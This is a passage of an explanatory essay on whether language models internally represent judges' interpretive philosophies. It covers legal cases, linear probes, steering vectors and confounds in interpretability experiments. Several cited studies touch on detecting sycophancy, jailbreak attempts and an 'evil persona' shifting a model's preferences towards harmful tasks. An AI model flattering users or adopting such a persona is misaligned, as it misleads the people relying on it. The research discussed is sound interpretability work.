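# Do Language Models Represent Judicial Interpretive Philosophy Internally?

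## Interpretive philosophies and the internal states of a language model

Judges can agree on the facts of a case and which statute governs it but still disagree about what the statute means. Often they disagree because they hold different general views of how to read law, called interpretive stances or interpretive philosophies. Textualists put the enacted words first, while purposivists read those words in light of what the legislature was trying to achieve.

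Large language models learned to write partly from judicial opinions and commentary on them, and they can argue as textualists, who put a statute's words first, or as purposivists, who put its purpose first. Their arguments alone do not reveal whether some pattern in the numbers a model computes while working through a legal problem tracks the difference between these approaches, or whether changing that pattern would change the model's reasoning. No study published by December 2026 appears to have isolated such a pattern, so the evidence is indirect. Interpreting it requires some knowledge of law and linear algebra.

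### Textualism, purposivism and their relatives

Textualism and purposivism are the dominant American approaches to interpreting statutes. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Interpretation* (2023), both hold that the legislature makes the law and courts carry it out. Both also accept that judges usually cannot know what the legislature actually intended about the dispute before them, since quite possibly nobody voting on the bill had thought about it. Both therefore rely on a hypothetical person. Purposivists ask what a reasonable legislator would have been trying to achieve with the statute, while textualists ask what a reasonable speaker of English would convey by its words.

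Textualists argue that the words are what Congress enacted, often after a compromise that looks odd from outside, and that a judge who looks for unexpressed intentions will tend to find the judge's own. Purposivists answer that legislators pass statutes to solve problems and explain those problems in committee reports and debates (the legislative history), so a court that ignores this material discards evidence of the legislative purpose it means to respect.

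The two views diverge sharply in *Arlington Central School District v. Murphy* (2006). Parents who had won a case under a disability-education statute wanted the school district to pay for the expert who had helped them. The statute allowed "reasonable attorneys' fees as part of the costs". Justice Samuel Alito, writing for the majority, found nothing in those words to suggest that they covered expert fees, and he would not use the statute's goals or legislative history to add them. Justice Stephen Breyer relied on both in his dissent. He conceded that his interpretation was "linguistically the less natural" but defended it as "legislatively the more likely".

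In the parallel dispute over constitutions, originalism is the view that a constitution's meaning was fixed at its adoption and that this original meaning should decide the case where judges can discern it. Living constitutionalism holds that the meaning adapts as the country changes. Rutkowski, in *Constitutional Interpretation Styles of US Supreme Court Justices*, describes its adherents as looking for the "spirit" of a clause where the Constitution is not explicit.

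Originalism and textualism can conflict, although Krishnamurthi (2026), in *We Can't Be Originalists and Textualists Now*, calls the two theories kin. Krishnamurthi's example is *Wolford v. Lopez*, a recent case in which the Supreme Court struck down a Hawaii law that barred people from carrying guns on private property open to the public without the owner's express consent. Hawaii had cited early statutes, worded very similarly to the modern law, that forbade carrying a gun on someone else's plantation without permission. The Court set them aside because their purpose was to stop unauthorised hunting, so its originalist test of the modern law depended on a purposive reading of the old statutes.

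Formalism, a looser term, means deciding cases by strictly applying legal rules, with little weight given to consequences or sympathy. Critics often call textualism too formalistic, but a judge can be a formalist without being a textualist, for example by rigidly applying a rule from an earlier case when no statute is involved. The natural opponent of a formalist is a pragmatist such as the former federal judge Richard Posner, who wanted judges to openly weigh the practical results of their rulings.

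None of these positions is a single rule that one could write down and check. The Congressional Research Service lists five kinds of evidence that judges use most: ordinary meaning, statutory context, the canons of construction (standing presumptions about how statutes work), legislative history, and how the law has operated or would operate in practice. Judges of both schools use all five. Most modern purposivists start from the text and treat it as the outer limit of what a statute can mean, while most textualists look beyond the words to their context, including the problem Congress was addressing. A judge's theory is visible in the order in which the judge considers these kinds of evidence and the weight given to each.

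Many judges do not commit to a single interpretive philosophy. Abbe Gluck and Posner surveyed 42 federal appellate judges and described their usual approach as "intentional eclecticism". Justice Elena Kagan said in 2015 that "we're all textualists now", but took it back in a 2022 dissent, writing that the Court was textualist only when that suited it.

### Is a fish a "tangible object"?

In August 2007 an officer inspecting a fishing boat in the Gulf of Mexico measured 72 red grouper shorter than the 20-inch legal minimum. The officer put them in crates and told the captain, John Yates, to leave them there until the boat reached port. Yates had a crew member throw them overboard and replaced them with other fish from the catch. Keeping undersized grouper is a civil offence, punishable by a fine or a suspended licence. But prosecutors charged Yates under a criminal statute, 18 U.S.C. § 1519,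 which carries up to 20 years in prison for anyone who destroys, conceals or falsifies "any record, document, or tangible object" to obstruct a federal investigation. Congress had passed it in 2002 as part of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, after the energy company Enron collapsed and its auditor turned out to have destroyed potentially incriminating documents. Yates was sentenced to 30 days in jail and appealed.

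The U.S. Supreme Court ruled 5–4 for the fisherman in *Yates v. United States* (2015), without a majority opinion. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, writing for a plurality of four, accepted that a fish is a "tangible object" in the dictionary sense. But she argued that words can change meaning with context, and that the context here called for a narrower reading. The heading of § 1519 mentions only records, and Congress placed the section next to specialised provisions on matters such as audits and the examination of banks. Another section of the same Act, § 1512(c)(1), already covered tampering with any "other object", and would have been almost redundant if § 1519 covered every object.

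Ginsburg then applied two canons. *Noscitur a sociis* holds that a word takes its meaning from its neighbours, and *ejusdem generis* that a general term at the end of a list covers things like the specific ones before it. The neighbours of "tangible object" are "record" and "document". She also relied on the Act's purpose, which was to deal with corporate and accounting deception, and reasoned that including fish would cut the section loose from its "financial-fraud mooring". The plurality concluded that a tangible object must be one that people use to record or preserve information. The rule of lenity, which settles ambiguity in a criminal statute in the defendant's favour, would resolve any remaining doubt.

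Alito supplied the fifth vote on narrower grounds, from the statute's nouns, verbs and title taken together. (One of the verbs is "makes a false entry in", and Alito asked how anyone could do that to a fish.)

Kagan, in a dissent that the textualist Antonin Scalia joined, relied on the ordinary meaning of the words, writing that "A 'tangible object' is an object that's tangible." She argued that the word "any" before the phrase makes it broader still. Dozens of federal laws and rules use this phrase or "tangible thing", and courts had applied them to guns, heroin and cattle. Kagan also argued that canons exist to resolve ambiguity, and that the plurality was using them to create it. In her view, a legislature drafting broadly will always produce a few verbs that do not fit every noun, as with the awkward verb here, and overlap between two criminal provisions is ordinary.

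Kagan also considered the statute's purpose. Earlier law punished people who induced someone else to destroy any kind of evidence, but not those who destroyed it themselves. Congress wrote § 1519 to close that gap, and a captain who dumps the fish obstructs an investigation just as much as one who shreds the catch log. Kagan called § 1519 "a bad law", too broad and too harsh, but said the Court had no authority to rewrite it.

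The case is usually summarized as purpose and context against plain text, which seems a fair description of what each opinion emphasizes but a poor one of the arguments each contains. Most of Ginsburg's arguments concern headings, lists and grammar, and canons of construction are closer to textualism than to purposivism. Kagan cites a Senate report and argues at some length about what Congress wanted. Both opinions use the words "text", "context" and "purpose" often, and each attributes a purpose to the Act, a narrow one about financial records in Ginsburg's and a wide one about evidence in Kagan's. The opinions differ in what can override ordinary meaning. Ginsburg allows the Act's context and purpose to narrow a phrase whose ordinary meaning is undisputed, while Kagan keeps that meaning unless the context displaces it and uses purpose only to confirm it.

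Labeling opinions by stance is further complicated because the stated method may not fully explain the result. A *Harvard Law Review* comment on *Yates v. United States*, for example, argues that a constitutional concern about fair notice underlay the plurality's statutory arguments. Labeling the judge is also no substitute for labeling the opinion. Rutkowski classified 37 justices from newspaper editorials written before their confirmation and placed Kagan under "living document", a label that is no guide to her dissent in *Yates*. Her criticism of § 1519 is more useful evidence, because a judge's method is easiest to see when it leads to a result the judge dislikes.

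### Judges as vectors

The idea that a judge's outlook might correspond to a position in a mathematical space is older than today's language models. In *Judge Vectors*, Ash and Chen (2018) applied an algorithm called Doc2Vec to the opinions of the U.S. federal appellate courts. Doc2Vec learns to predict the words of a document, and in doing so assigns each document a vector, here a list of 200 numbers, so that documents with similar language lie close together. To compare judges, they subtracted from each opinion's vector the average for the same court, topic and year, then averaged the results across each judge's opinions.

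With judges as points in a space, one can ask whether a direction in that space means something. In ordinary word vectors some directions do: subtract "state" from "governor", add "city", and the result lies near "mayor". Ash and Chen suggested that legal vectors might contain "directions or clusters for originalists", but they did not test for any. What they measured was whether known groups of judges separated when they flattened the vectors into a two-dimensional plot. Judges born in different decades did separate. Judges appointed by presidents of different parties did not, and neither did graduates of different law schools. (With other averages subtracted, the vectors also separated courts, decades and legal topics.)

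The null result for party is weak evidence, since a two-dimensional picture can fail to show a direction that exists in 200 dimensions, and Ash and Chen suspected that ideology might lie in phrases that their word-based model missed. The larger limitation is that a Doc2Vec vector only summarises how an opinion was worded and plays no part in any decision.

### Activations and the residual stream

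A language model computes vectors too, and it computes its answers from them. The model first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, typically of several thousand numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, describe a standard layer as two computations. Attention brings in information from other tokens. A small network called a multi-layer perceptron then transforms each token's vector separately. The layer adds both results to the vector it received:

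h_ℓ = h_{ℓ−1} + a_ℓ + m_ℓ

Here h_ℓ is a token's vector after layer ℓ, and a_ℓ and m_ℓ are what attention and the perceptron added to it. This running vector is called the residual stream, and the numbers a model computes at each layer are called its activations. Because layers add to the stream, anything an early layer adds stays available to later layers unless one of them cancels it. For example, the vector for the token "object" in § 1519 starts out much the same as in any other sentence, but some layers later it can also carry information about "record", "document" and any details about Enron in the prompt.

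According to the linear representation hypothesis, a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of such vectors. How far h extends along that direction measures how strongly the concept is present, and adding more of the direction to h shifts the model's behaviour accordingly. The strong form of the hypothesis says this holds for all concepts, and the weaker form says it holds for some. Barez and colleagues report good support for the weaker form and list a fair number of counterexamples to the strong one.

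A model could have a direction for interpretive stance even if only the weak form is true, but the weak form does not guarantee one. A stance governs how a reader weighs evidence across a whole argument, so it is more diffuse than a property such as whether a sentence is in the past tense. A model might represent it across several directions, or not linearly at all. Even a direction that works may capture only part of how the model represents stance. Researchers have found a direction that moves models towards or away from refusing requests, but Barez and colleagues caution that this does not make it the only representation of refusal.

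### Reading a direction and changing it

The simplest way to look for a direction is a linear probe. A researcher runs labelled passages through the model, some textualist and some purposivist, records h for each at a chosen layer, and fits a classifier of the form

score = w·h + b

where w is a list of weights, one for each number in h, and b is a constant. The dot product w·h multiplies each number by its weight and sums the results. A positive score means "textualist", a negative one "purposivist", and the test is how often the probe is right on passages that it did not see in training.

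A second method needs no classifier. The difference-in-means vector is the average activation for one group minus the average for the other:

v = mean(h, textualist) − mean(h, purposivist)

Suppose h has only two numbers, and textualist passages average (3, 2) while purposivist ones average (1, 2). Then v = (2, 0), and a probe with w = (1, 0) and b = −2 scores the two averages at +1 and −1. Now suppose the second number tracks criminal law, and the textualist sample happens to contain more criminal cases, so its average is (3, 5). Then v becomes (2, 3), which points more towards criminal law than towards textualism. A probe can rely on the same accidental difference, or on vocabulary alone, so a careful study also trains a lexical baseline, a classifier that uses only the words.

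Steering uses a direction to intervene. While the model runs, the researcher replaces the activation at some layer with

h′ = h + αv

where α sets the strength, and a negative α pushes the opposite way. In the first version of the toy example, adding v once to a purposivist activation of (1, 2) gives (3, 2), exactly where the textualist passages lie. The probe's score rises too, but it would have done so whatever v meant, since adding αv changes w·h by α(w·v) as a matter of arithmetic. Only a change in what the model goes on to write counts as evidence that the direction matters.

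Unlike probes and mean differences, a sparse autoencoder does not require the researcher to decide in advance what to look for. It is a second network, trained without labels, that re-expresses each activation as a combination of a few features from a very large set. Researchers then inspect the features to work out what each one responds to. One feature might, for example, be active on arguments from legislative purpose.

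Whether a language model represents judges' philosophies is a question in three parts: whether its activations encode the interpretive stance in any form, whether a method as simple as a linear probe can recover it, and whether the model uses it, so that altering the representation alters the legal reasoning. A successful probe does not show that the model uses what the probe recovers. For example, the decade of a judge's birth showed up clearly in Ash and Chen's vectors, but it is implausible that judges decide cases by considering when they were born.

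## What would show a representation of interpretive stance rather than of wording

Suppose a researcher trains a linear probe on a language model's activations on a few hundred judicial opinions, and the probe distinguishes textualist opinions from purposivist ones 90% of the time. That result would be encouraging, but it would have at least five possible explanations, three of them unrelated to interpretive philosophy.

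The most mundane explanation for a probe's success at telling textualist from purposivist opinions is vocabulary. Textualist opinions are full of phrases like "plain meaning" and purposivist ones of phrases like "Congress intended", and a model's activations carry plenty of information about the words it has just processed. The probe could also be detecting the author. If Scalia wrote most of the textualist sample and Breyer most of the purposivist one, the probe could separate them by any distinctive feature of Scalia's prose, such as his sarcasm. Or it could be detecting who won, if the textualist opinions in the sample favour the government more often than the purposivist ones do.

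The other two candidates do concern stance. Recognised stance is the stance a model detects in someone else's text. Adopted stance is the one that governs the model's own legal reasoning, for example when it gets § 1519 and the facts of *Yates* and has to decide whether a fish is a "tangible object". A model can recognise one stance while adopting another, just as a law student who thinks textualism is a mistake can still identify a textualist argument. A model that writes a purposivist reply to Kagan's dissent presumably has to represent her argument as textualist while arguing against it.

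A probe therefore shows recognition only if it still identifies the interpretive stance when vocabulary, author and outcome no longer predict it. Showing adoption also requires that the probe's output change with the model's own interpretive method, and that altering the activations change how the model reasons.

### Word counts, shuffled labels and disguised arguments

The easiest check is to compare the probe with a lexical baseline. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026), which probes models for whether a prompt is unsafe, represented each prompt by its TF-IDF scores, which record how often each word occurs and give less weight to words found in most prompts. It then fitted the same kind of classifier as the probe to these scores instead of activations. The study also tried adjacent word pairs, short runs of characters and prompt length,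 and kept the best performer as the baseline. Length is worth including because a classifier that only counts characters will do rather well if the purposivist sample consists of long opinions that work through committee reports.

Many of these comparisons use AUC (or AUROC), short for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. If two textualist passages score 3 and 1 on a probe, and two purposivist passages score 2 and 0, the textualist passage scores higher in three of the four possible textualist-purposivist pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Unlike accuracy, AUC does not depend on where the researcher puts the cut-off between the two labels.

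Classifiers that use only the words in a text can perform well on some tasks. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) reports that they reached AUCs of 0.90 to 0.98 at detecting toxic text and attempts to bypass a model's safeguards. For sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) found a word-based classifier within 0.01 to 0.03 AUC of the activation probe on Gemma-3-12B and within 0.03 to 0.08 on Llama-3.1-8B. The gap was larger for sentiment than for sycophancy. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* reports sentiment AUCs of 0.83 for words and 0.97 for activations, because a word count can't detect that "not bad" is praise.

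Perhaps the closest analogue to stance is the kind of thinking a text demands. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Cognitive Complexity in LLMs via Linear Probing* (2026) sorted questions by the six levels of Bloom's taxonomy, which teachers use to grade questions from simple recall upwards. Guessing would score 16.7%, while word counts scored 73% and a probe of the model's activations scored 90%. The activations therefore held something that the word counts missed, but comparing the probe only with guessing would have greatly overstated how much. Results for stance could easily follow the same pattern, because judges tend to announce their methods, and word counts matched the probe in a legal-factor experiment described later.

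If word counts predict interpretive stance as well as activations do, the model may still represent the concept, but results on this dataset can't distinguish that from a representation of wording. A higher score for the probe is also weak evidence, because word counts ignore word order and synonyms. A stronger baseline trains the classifier on the output of a separate encoder, a network that turns a passage into a vector summarising its content.

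Shuffling the labels checks whether a probe can score above chance when the labels carry no information. The researcher assigns the training labels at random, retrains the probe and tests it as before. *From Encoding to Generation* (2026) did this with a probe that sorts descriptions into ten emotions, and accuracy fell to 10.6%, where guessing gives 10%. The check matters because a linear classifier with 4,096 activation values per opinion can perfectly fit almost any labelling of a few hundred opinions, including a random one, so high accuracy on its training data is not evidence that the activations encode the label. But shuffling breaks the link between the labels and everything else, including vocabulary, so chance-level accuracy after shuffling cannot rule out that the original probe relied on vocabulary. In the same emotion experiment, a classifier using word counts scored 54.6% and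 the best probe scored 63.6%.

Control tasks are a more pointed version of the idea. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed giving the inputs arbitrary labels that a probe could learn only by memorising them, and then subtracting. In the formula that Barez and colleagues give,

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

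A probe with high selectivity does well on the real labels and badly on the arbitrary ones. Judging probes this way assumes that accuracy on the arbitrary labels measures only the probe's own capacity to memorise. But *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that this accuracy dropped substantially when the model's weights were random, so it depends partly on what the representation makes easy to pick out.

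Random labels can help test whether a probe is detecting interpretive stance or just recognizing individual judges. A researcher gives each judge a random label, trains a probe on some of each judge's opinions and tests it on the rest. The labels mean nothing, so the probe can succeed only by telling the judges apart. If it scores 85% on this task and 90% on the real stance labels, its selectivity is only five points, and it may mostly be identifying judges. The remedy is to test on judges who do not appear in the training set.

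To test whether the probe relies on vocabulary, one can rewrite the test passages to keep the arguments but remove the telltale phrases, then check that the lexical baseline drops to near chance while the probe stays accurate. A harder test puts each argument in the other side's words, which a classifier that relies on vocabulary should get wrong. For example, "The plain meaning of this Act lies in the fraud that prompted it" is purposivist in substance, and "Congress's purpose is best served by enforcing the word 'any' as written" is close to textualist.

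*Structured but Silent* (2026) did something similar for the kinds of capability a user's request calls for. On 220 requests with deliberately misleading surface cues, probes on Llama 3.1 8B identified the targeted property 79% of the time, compared with about 62% for word-based classifiers. Of the kinds of probing evidence that a text-only confound could still have spoiled, this seems to me the most persuasive, and it is easy to collect.

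The last probing test is transfer to another area of law. A probe that has learned to detect textualism from criminal cases, rather than just its wording, should still work on tax or environmental cases, where the statutes, parties and stock phrases differ. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) report an encouraging result in *Inside the Unfair Judge*, which studies models that grade other models' answers. These models change their scores in response to irrelevant cues, such as a note that 92% of reviewers found the answer helpful. A linear predictor built on the directions for these biases predicted degraded scores on three benchmarks absent from its training data with an AUC of 0.82, compared with about 0.63 for a text-based predictor. Shared vocabulary can't easily explain a gap that large on unfamiliar material. In law, however, a failure to transfer would be harder to interpret, because a model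 might represent purposivism along different directions in tax and criminal cases. It would then have a representation of stance in each area, but no single one shared between them.

### When method and outcome go together

None of these tests deals properly with the outcome of the case, which can follow method from one area of law to another. A small invented example shows how much damage this can do. Suppose that an activation is simply a sum,

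h = b + M·m + O·o

where b is a fixed vector, M is 1 for a textualist opinion and 0 for a purposivist one, and O is 1 when the government wins and 0 when it loses. The vector m is what textualism adds to the activation, and o is what a ruling for the government adds. Now suppose the government wins in 80% of the textualist opinions and 20% of the purposivist ones. The two averages are

textualist: b + m + 0.8o

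purposivist: b + 0.2o

and the difference in means is

v = m + 0.6o

The researcher wanted m and has ended up with a mixture. It may not even be mostly m. If o is three times as long as m and perpendicular to it, the mixture contains 1.8 units of outcome for every unit of method, and its cosine with o is 0.87. (Cosine measures how closely two vectors line up: 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular.)

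Steering with v adds αm + 0.6αo to the activation. If the later layers of the model use o to produce the verdict and ignore m, the model will rule for the government more often as α rises. A researcher who looks only at verdicts will conclude that making the model more textualist makes it more favourable to the government, even though method had no effect. Probes can go wrong in the same way. A probe that detects only the winner would label 80% of this sample correctly, and its errors would all be opinions in which method and outcome do not follow the usual pairing.

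The fix is to have the government win equally often in both groups. With a rate of 50% in each, the averages are b + m + 0.5o and b + 0.5o, and their difference is exactly m. This is a two-by-two design with equal numbers of textualist wins, textualist losses, purposivist wins and purposivist losses. Shi uses a similar design in work on moral reasoning described later. Real opinions will rarely fill the four cells evenly, but a researcher can average within each cell first and then weight the cells equally, and the difference is again m. The resulting estimate is noisier, because with 100 textualist opinions the average for one cell would rest on only 20.

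Balancing works this well only because the example assumes that the effects of method and outcome add. If the model represents textualism differently when the government wins, the balanced difference is an average of two different vectors. To check for this, one can compute the textualist-minus-purposivist difference separately for government wins and losses and compare the two. The same arithmetic applies to every other property that differs between the groups, such as the share of criminal cases.

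Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, deliberately created an error of this sort. They built steering vectors for ten concepts from AxBench, a steering benchmark, once with a natural mix of topics and once with about 90% of the examples from a single topic cluster. They subtracted the average over all the concepts from the average for the target concept, a variant of the difference in means. With the lopsided data, the vector's cosine with the topic direction reached 0.849 and its steering score fell from 0.565 to 0.306. Deleting the topic direction brought the score back to 0.583, but this requires knowing what the confound is. Their own method, which suppresses directions along which the other concepts also vary, recovered most of the loss (0.543) without topic labels. It would not obviously help with a confound that only the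 target group has.

### A text's stance and the model's own

Even a perfectly balanced experiment on judges' opinions can't separate the stance a model recognises from the stance it adopts, because the model sees only other people's reasoning. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, faced a similar problem when they looked for a direction that tracks which tasks a model favours. They had Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B choose between pairs of tasks from a pool of 6,000, and used the choices to score each task. Then they trained a linear probe to predict the score from the activations on the task's prompt. On new tasks, the predictions correlated with the scores at 0.87 for Gemma and 0.94 for Qwen, and the correlations stayed above 0.8 on topics absent from the probe's training data.

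These high numbers might have a mundane explanation. *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, an earlier report on the project, points out that a model could represent "this is a math problem" and also like math problems, in which case the probe would only need to detect math. That direction would be descriptive, because it depends on what the task is. An evaluative direction depends on how much the model favours the task, so it should change when the preference changes but the task stays the same.

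Gilg and colleagues kept the tasks the same and changed the model's preferences. Adding an instruction such as "you adore cheese" changed which tasks the model chose, and on tasks related to the instruction's subject, the probe's scores moved with the choices (a correlation of about 0.95). They also compared 500 harmful tasks with harmless ones on the same topics. Under Gemma's default assistant persona, the harmful tasks scored 4.52 lower on the probe than the harmless ones. When an instruction gave the model an evil persona, they scored 1.15 higher. A probe trained on a separate text encoder, which processed the same conversations, gave the harmful tasks lower scores under both personas.

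This is good evidence, though the encoder comparison is less decisive than it looks. The encoder's scores did reverse when the instruction was "you must lie" and the probe had to separate true statements from false ones, so the text of the instruction alone can sometimes cause a reversal. The probe's correlation with the evil persona's preferences was also only 0.24. That is still striking, because those preferences correlated slightly negatively with the assistant's, but it leaves most of the variation unexplained.

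A legal version of the experiment would put Kagan's dissent in the prompt and ask the model to decide a new case, once as a textualist and once as a purposivist. The dissent is textualist under either instruction, so a direction for recognised stance should give the same reading on its tokens both times. A direction for adopted stance should change on the tokens where the model works through the new case. But the instruction contains the word "textualist", which later tokens can draw on through attention, so that change could reflect wording rather than stance. A cleaner test would leave out the instruction to adopt a stance. The model would then presumably reason from text in some cases and from purpose in others, and the test would check whether the probe's reading just before the model starts writing predicts which it will do.

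### Changing the reasoning

Even if a direction predicts interpretive stance, the model may not use it. Showing that it does requires an intervention, which can produce misleading results for different reasons.

The effect should grow with the strength of the push and reverse with its sign. The model should rely more on the enacted words when α is above zero and more on the statute's goals when α is below zero. A push in only one direction is weaker evidence, because damage to a model can also move its answers one way, for instance towards a default answer. Gilg and colleagues found a very clear effect in both directions when they added their preference vector to the tokens of one task and subtracted it from those of the other. Gemma's probability of choosing the first task rose from about 0.01 at the strongest negative setting to about 0.99 at the strongest positive one. (They report this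 for Gemma only, and chose the range of strengths to display after seeing the results.) Xu and colleagues likewise steered one way to reproduce biased grading on clean answers and the other way to restore normal grading on biased answers.

Random vectors of equal length provide the comparison, because adding any large enough vector will disturb a model. Random vectors had no effect in the preference experiment and about a tenth of the effect in the grading experiment. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that random vectors made a model's ratings worse in all 20 of its cross-domain runs, but never came close to the upward shift that the mean-difference vectors produced. So the comparison should cover the direction of the change as well as its size.

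However, the mixture m + 0.6o from the invented example would easily meet this standard, because o is a real direction that the model uses. A study of stance should therefore also steer with o alone and show that the stance vector has a different effect.

Steering must also leave the model able to write coherently. Strong steering produces repetition and nonsense, which do not show a change in interpretive philosophy. Xenos and colleagues counted steering as successful only at strengths where fluency and attention to the prompt both stayed above 85%, at least for emotions and personality traits. For legal analysis, I would also check that the model still gets the facts and the statute's wording right. Steering can fail in less obvious ways too. In *FaithSteer-BENCH*, Ding, Hu and colleagues (2026) fixed each method's strength in advance and then varied the conditions. Some methods lowered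 scores on unrelated tests of general ability, and modest changes to the prompt could undo much of the steering's effect. In one experiment on hallucination, steering raised a score for the intended behaviour from 0.59 to 0.78, but the score fell to 0.67 when the prompt included a role instruction.

For legal reasoning, the most important requirement is that the reasons change along with the verdict. A model steered towards textualism on the facts of *Yates* should discuss the word "any" more and Enron less. When text and purpose lead to the same result, the reasons should change but the verdict should not. Pairs of cases in which the text favours the government in one and the defendant in the other provide an even better test. A real textualism vector should move the two verdicts in opposite directions, whereas an outcome vector would push both towards the government. Since steering could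 simply add "plain meaning" to an unchanged argument, graders should look at what kinds of evidence the model relies on and how much weight it gives them.

*Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (Yuan and Vlachos, 2026) shows that looking only at verdicts can mislead researchers. Models were given short logic problems and had to decide whether a premise entailed or contradicted a statement. One small model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, answered "entailment" every time. Yuan and Vlachos built a steering vector from the difference between successful and failed attempts. When they applied it only to the contradiction problems, accuracy on those problems rose from zero to 100%, which looks like a complete repair of the model's logic.

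But success and failure had almost perfectly matched the two labels, so the vector had captured the label, much as v captured the outcome above. When they applied it to entailment problems that the model already solved 99.6% of the time, accuracy fell to 40.4%, with 298 false "contradiction" answers out of 500. Adding a constant to the score of the desired label had the same effect as steering. Most tellingly, adding the vector only at the final label token reproduced the whole improvement, while adding it only during the written reasoning before the label produced none.

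That last comparison would transfer well to law. A researcher could steer the model while it writes its analysis, stop steering before the verdict, and see whether the verdict still changes. If the vector works only when applied at the word "affirmed", it represents affirming rather than an interpretive stance. The logic problems are artificial and the main model is tiny by current standards, but accuracy also collapsed on a subset of MNLI, a dataset of more natural sentences, falling to 35.4% on problems the model had handled well.

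### Why a good probe can be a bad steering vector

If a probe for stance passes every test above but steering with its direction has little effect, the model may still use stance, because the weak effect could have other explanations.

In the master's thesis *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) tested steering vectors in Llama 2-7B-Chat on 36 multiple-choice datasets about the behaviour and personality of AI assistants. For each behaviour, such as agreeing with some stated attitude, Braun computed a difference-in-means vector from 250 pairs of examples and tested it on 500 other prompts. On average the vectors made the intended answer more likely, but they made it less likely on about a third of the prompts. That share ranged from 3% for some behaviours to 50% for others.

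Braun found that steering was more reliable when the training activations had two properties. The first was agreement between the individual pairs. Each pair gives a difference vector, and the steering vector is the average of these. Differences that point in different directions partly cancel, which makes the average shorter. For example, the average of (1, 2) and (1, −2) is (1, 0). In the most steerable datasets, the individual differences were typically about twice as long as their average, compared with more than four times as long in the least steerable ones. The second property was clean separation between the two groups of activations along the steering vector.

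Interpretive stance seems likely to have this problem, because moving from purpose to text means something rather different in a dispute over expert fees than in a prosecution over fish. The activation differences may therefore point in different directions. Computing how well they agree across pairs before steering anything would test this with little compute.

Braun also trained classifiers to separate the two groups, and they did so with little or no overlap even for behaviours that steered badly. But the plots show this separation on the same 1,000 activations used to fit the classifiers, and each activation in that model has 4,096 numbers, enough to separate almost any labelling of 1,000 points. The separation therefore doesn't prove that the activations held information that steering failed to use. The thesis does establish that steering is unreliable and that this unreliability is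 linked to disagreement among the pairs. Braun also found that seven ways of writing the training prompts gave vectors with cosines as low as 0.07 to one another, yet roughly equal average effects. So a vector that steers stance successfully might be only one of several that would.

Steering can also work reliably in the wrong direction. In *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors*, Torop, Masoomi and Dy (2026) studied attention heads, the separate units that make up the attention step in each layer. They tested three models and five concepts, including truthfulness and refusal, and found heads whose difference-in-means vectors detected a concept very well but suppressed it when added. One vector in Qwen 2.5 14B detected wealth-seeking with an AUC of 0.97, but adding more of it made the model's answers less wealth-seeking. When they added such a vector, later heads that also detected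 the concept tended to respond as if it were absent.

Torop and colleagues searched for such vectors and kept the three strongest for each combination of model and concept, so the 45 they analysed do not show how common the problem is. It seems common enough to matter, because flipping the sign of the suspect heads in an established steering method improved results in 27 of 30 experiments. They do not claim to know why the inversion happens. A stance probe could have the same problem, so that adding a direction on which textualist opinions score high makes a model argue more like Breyer. This would still show that the model's behaviour depends on the direction, but it would weaken the case for treating the direction as a simple measure of how textualist the model's reasoning is.

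### Steering compared with prompting

Prompting a model to reason like a textualist is much easier than steering it to do so. Any steering experiment on stance should therefore include prompting as a comparison, and steering may not work better. On AxBench, where scores run from 0 to 2, Xenos and colleagues found that a short instruction scored 0.97 on Llama-3.1-8B and 1.03 on Gemma-2-9B, while their own steering method, the best of those they tested, scored 0.78 and 0.84. Steering did better than prompting on truthfulness, personality and emotion. Its effect also lasted better in one test of 20-turn conversations, where the share of replies that were both fluent and on the intended concept fell from 93% to 80% with steering and from 91% to 71% with prompting.

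Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, offer a partial explanation for why prompting sometimes beats steering. They compared a model's activations on the same response with and without a steering instruction in the prompt. The instruction changed the activations strongly at some tokens and barely at others, whereas ordinary steering adds the same vector at every token. They then trained an intervention to imitate a prompt by varying its strength from token to token. It outperformed existing steering methods and compared well with prompting on AxBench and on adopting personas.

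In legal reasoning, an instruction to follow the text should matter a great deal when the model decides whether to consult a committee report, and hardly at all when it restates a fact, such as that a boat was in the Gulf of Mexico. Steering the model towards textualism equally at every token could therefore fail even if a direction in its activations represents textualism well.

Prompting provides a baseline for judging the effect of steering, but it cannot replace steering as evidence, because a successful instruction shows that the model can adopt a stance without showing where or how it represents one. If the instruction "decide this as a textualist" changes the reasons in most cases and the vector changes them in hardly any, the vector captures little of what the instruction engages. If neither changes anything, the model may be unable to reason in the way requested, and a null result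 from steering is weak evidence about its representations.

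## Can models recognise interpretive philosophy in judges' opinions?

Researchers have tested whether models can identify a judge's interpretive approach by giving them judicial opinions and comparing their labels with those of lawyers. These tests measure only whether models recognise a judge's stance. Results have improved a great deal since 2023, but it is hard to tell what the models are responding to.

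### Early tests

*LegalBench* (Guha, Nyarko and colleagues, 2023) contains 162 tests of legal reasoning, two of them grouped under textualism. In one, a model reads a paragraph from an appeals court opinion and decides whether the court relied on the plain meaning of a statute. In the other, it decides whether the court relied on a dictionary. The correct answer is "no" if the paragraph mentions the tool only to criticise it.

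GPT-4 scored 84.7 out of 100 on plain meaning and 93.9 on dictionaries. A version of Flan-T5 with about 3 billion parameters, very small even at the time, scored 82.2 and 92.9. Since such a small model nearly matched GPT-4, these tasks probably don't require much understanding of legal theory. For dictionaries, a simple text search for "Webster's" might also score well.

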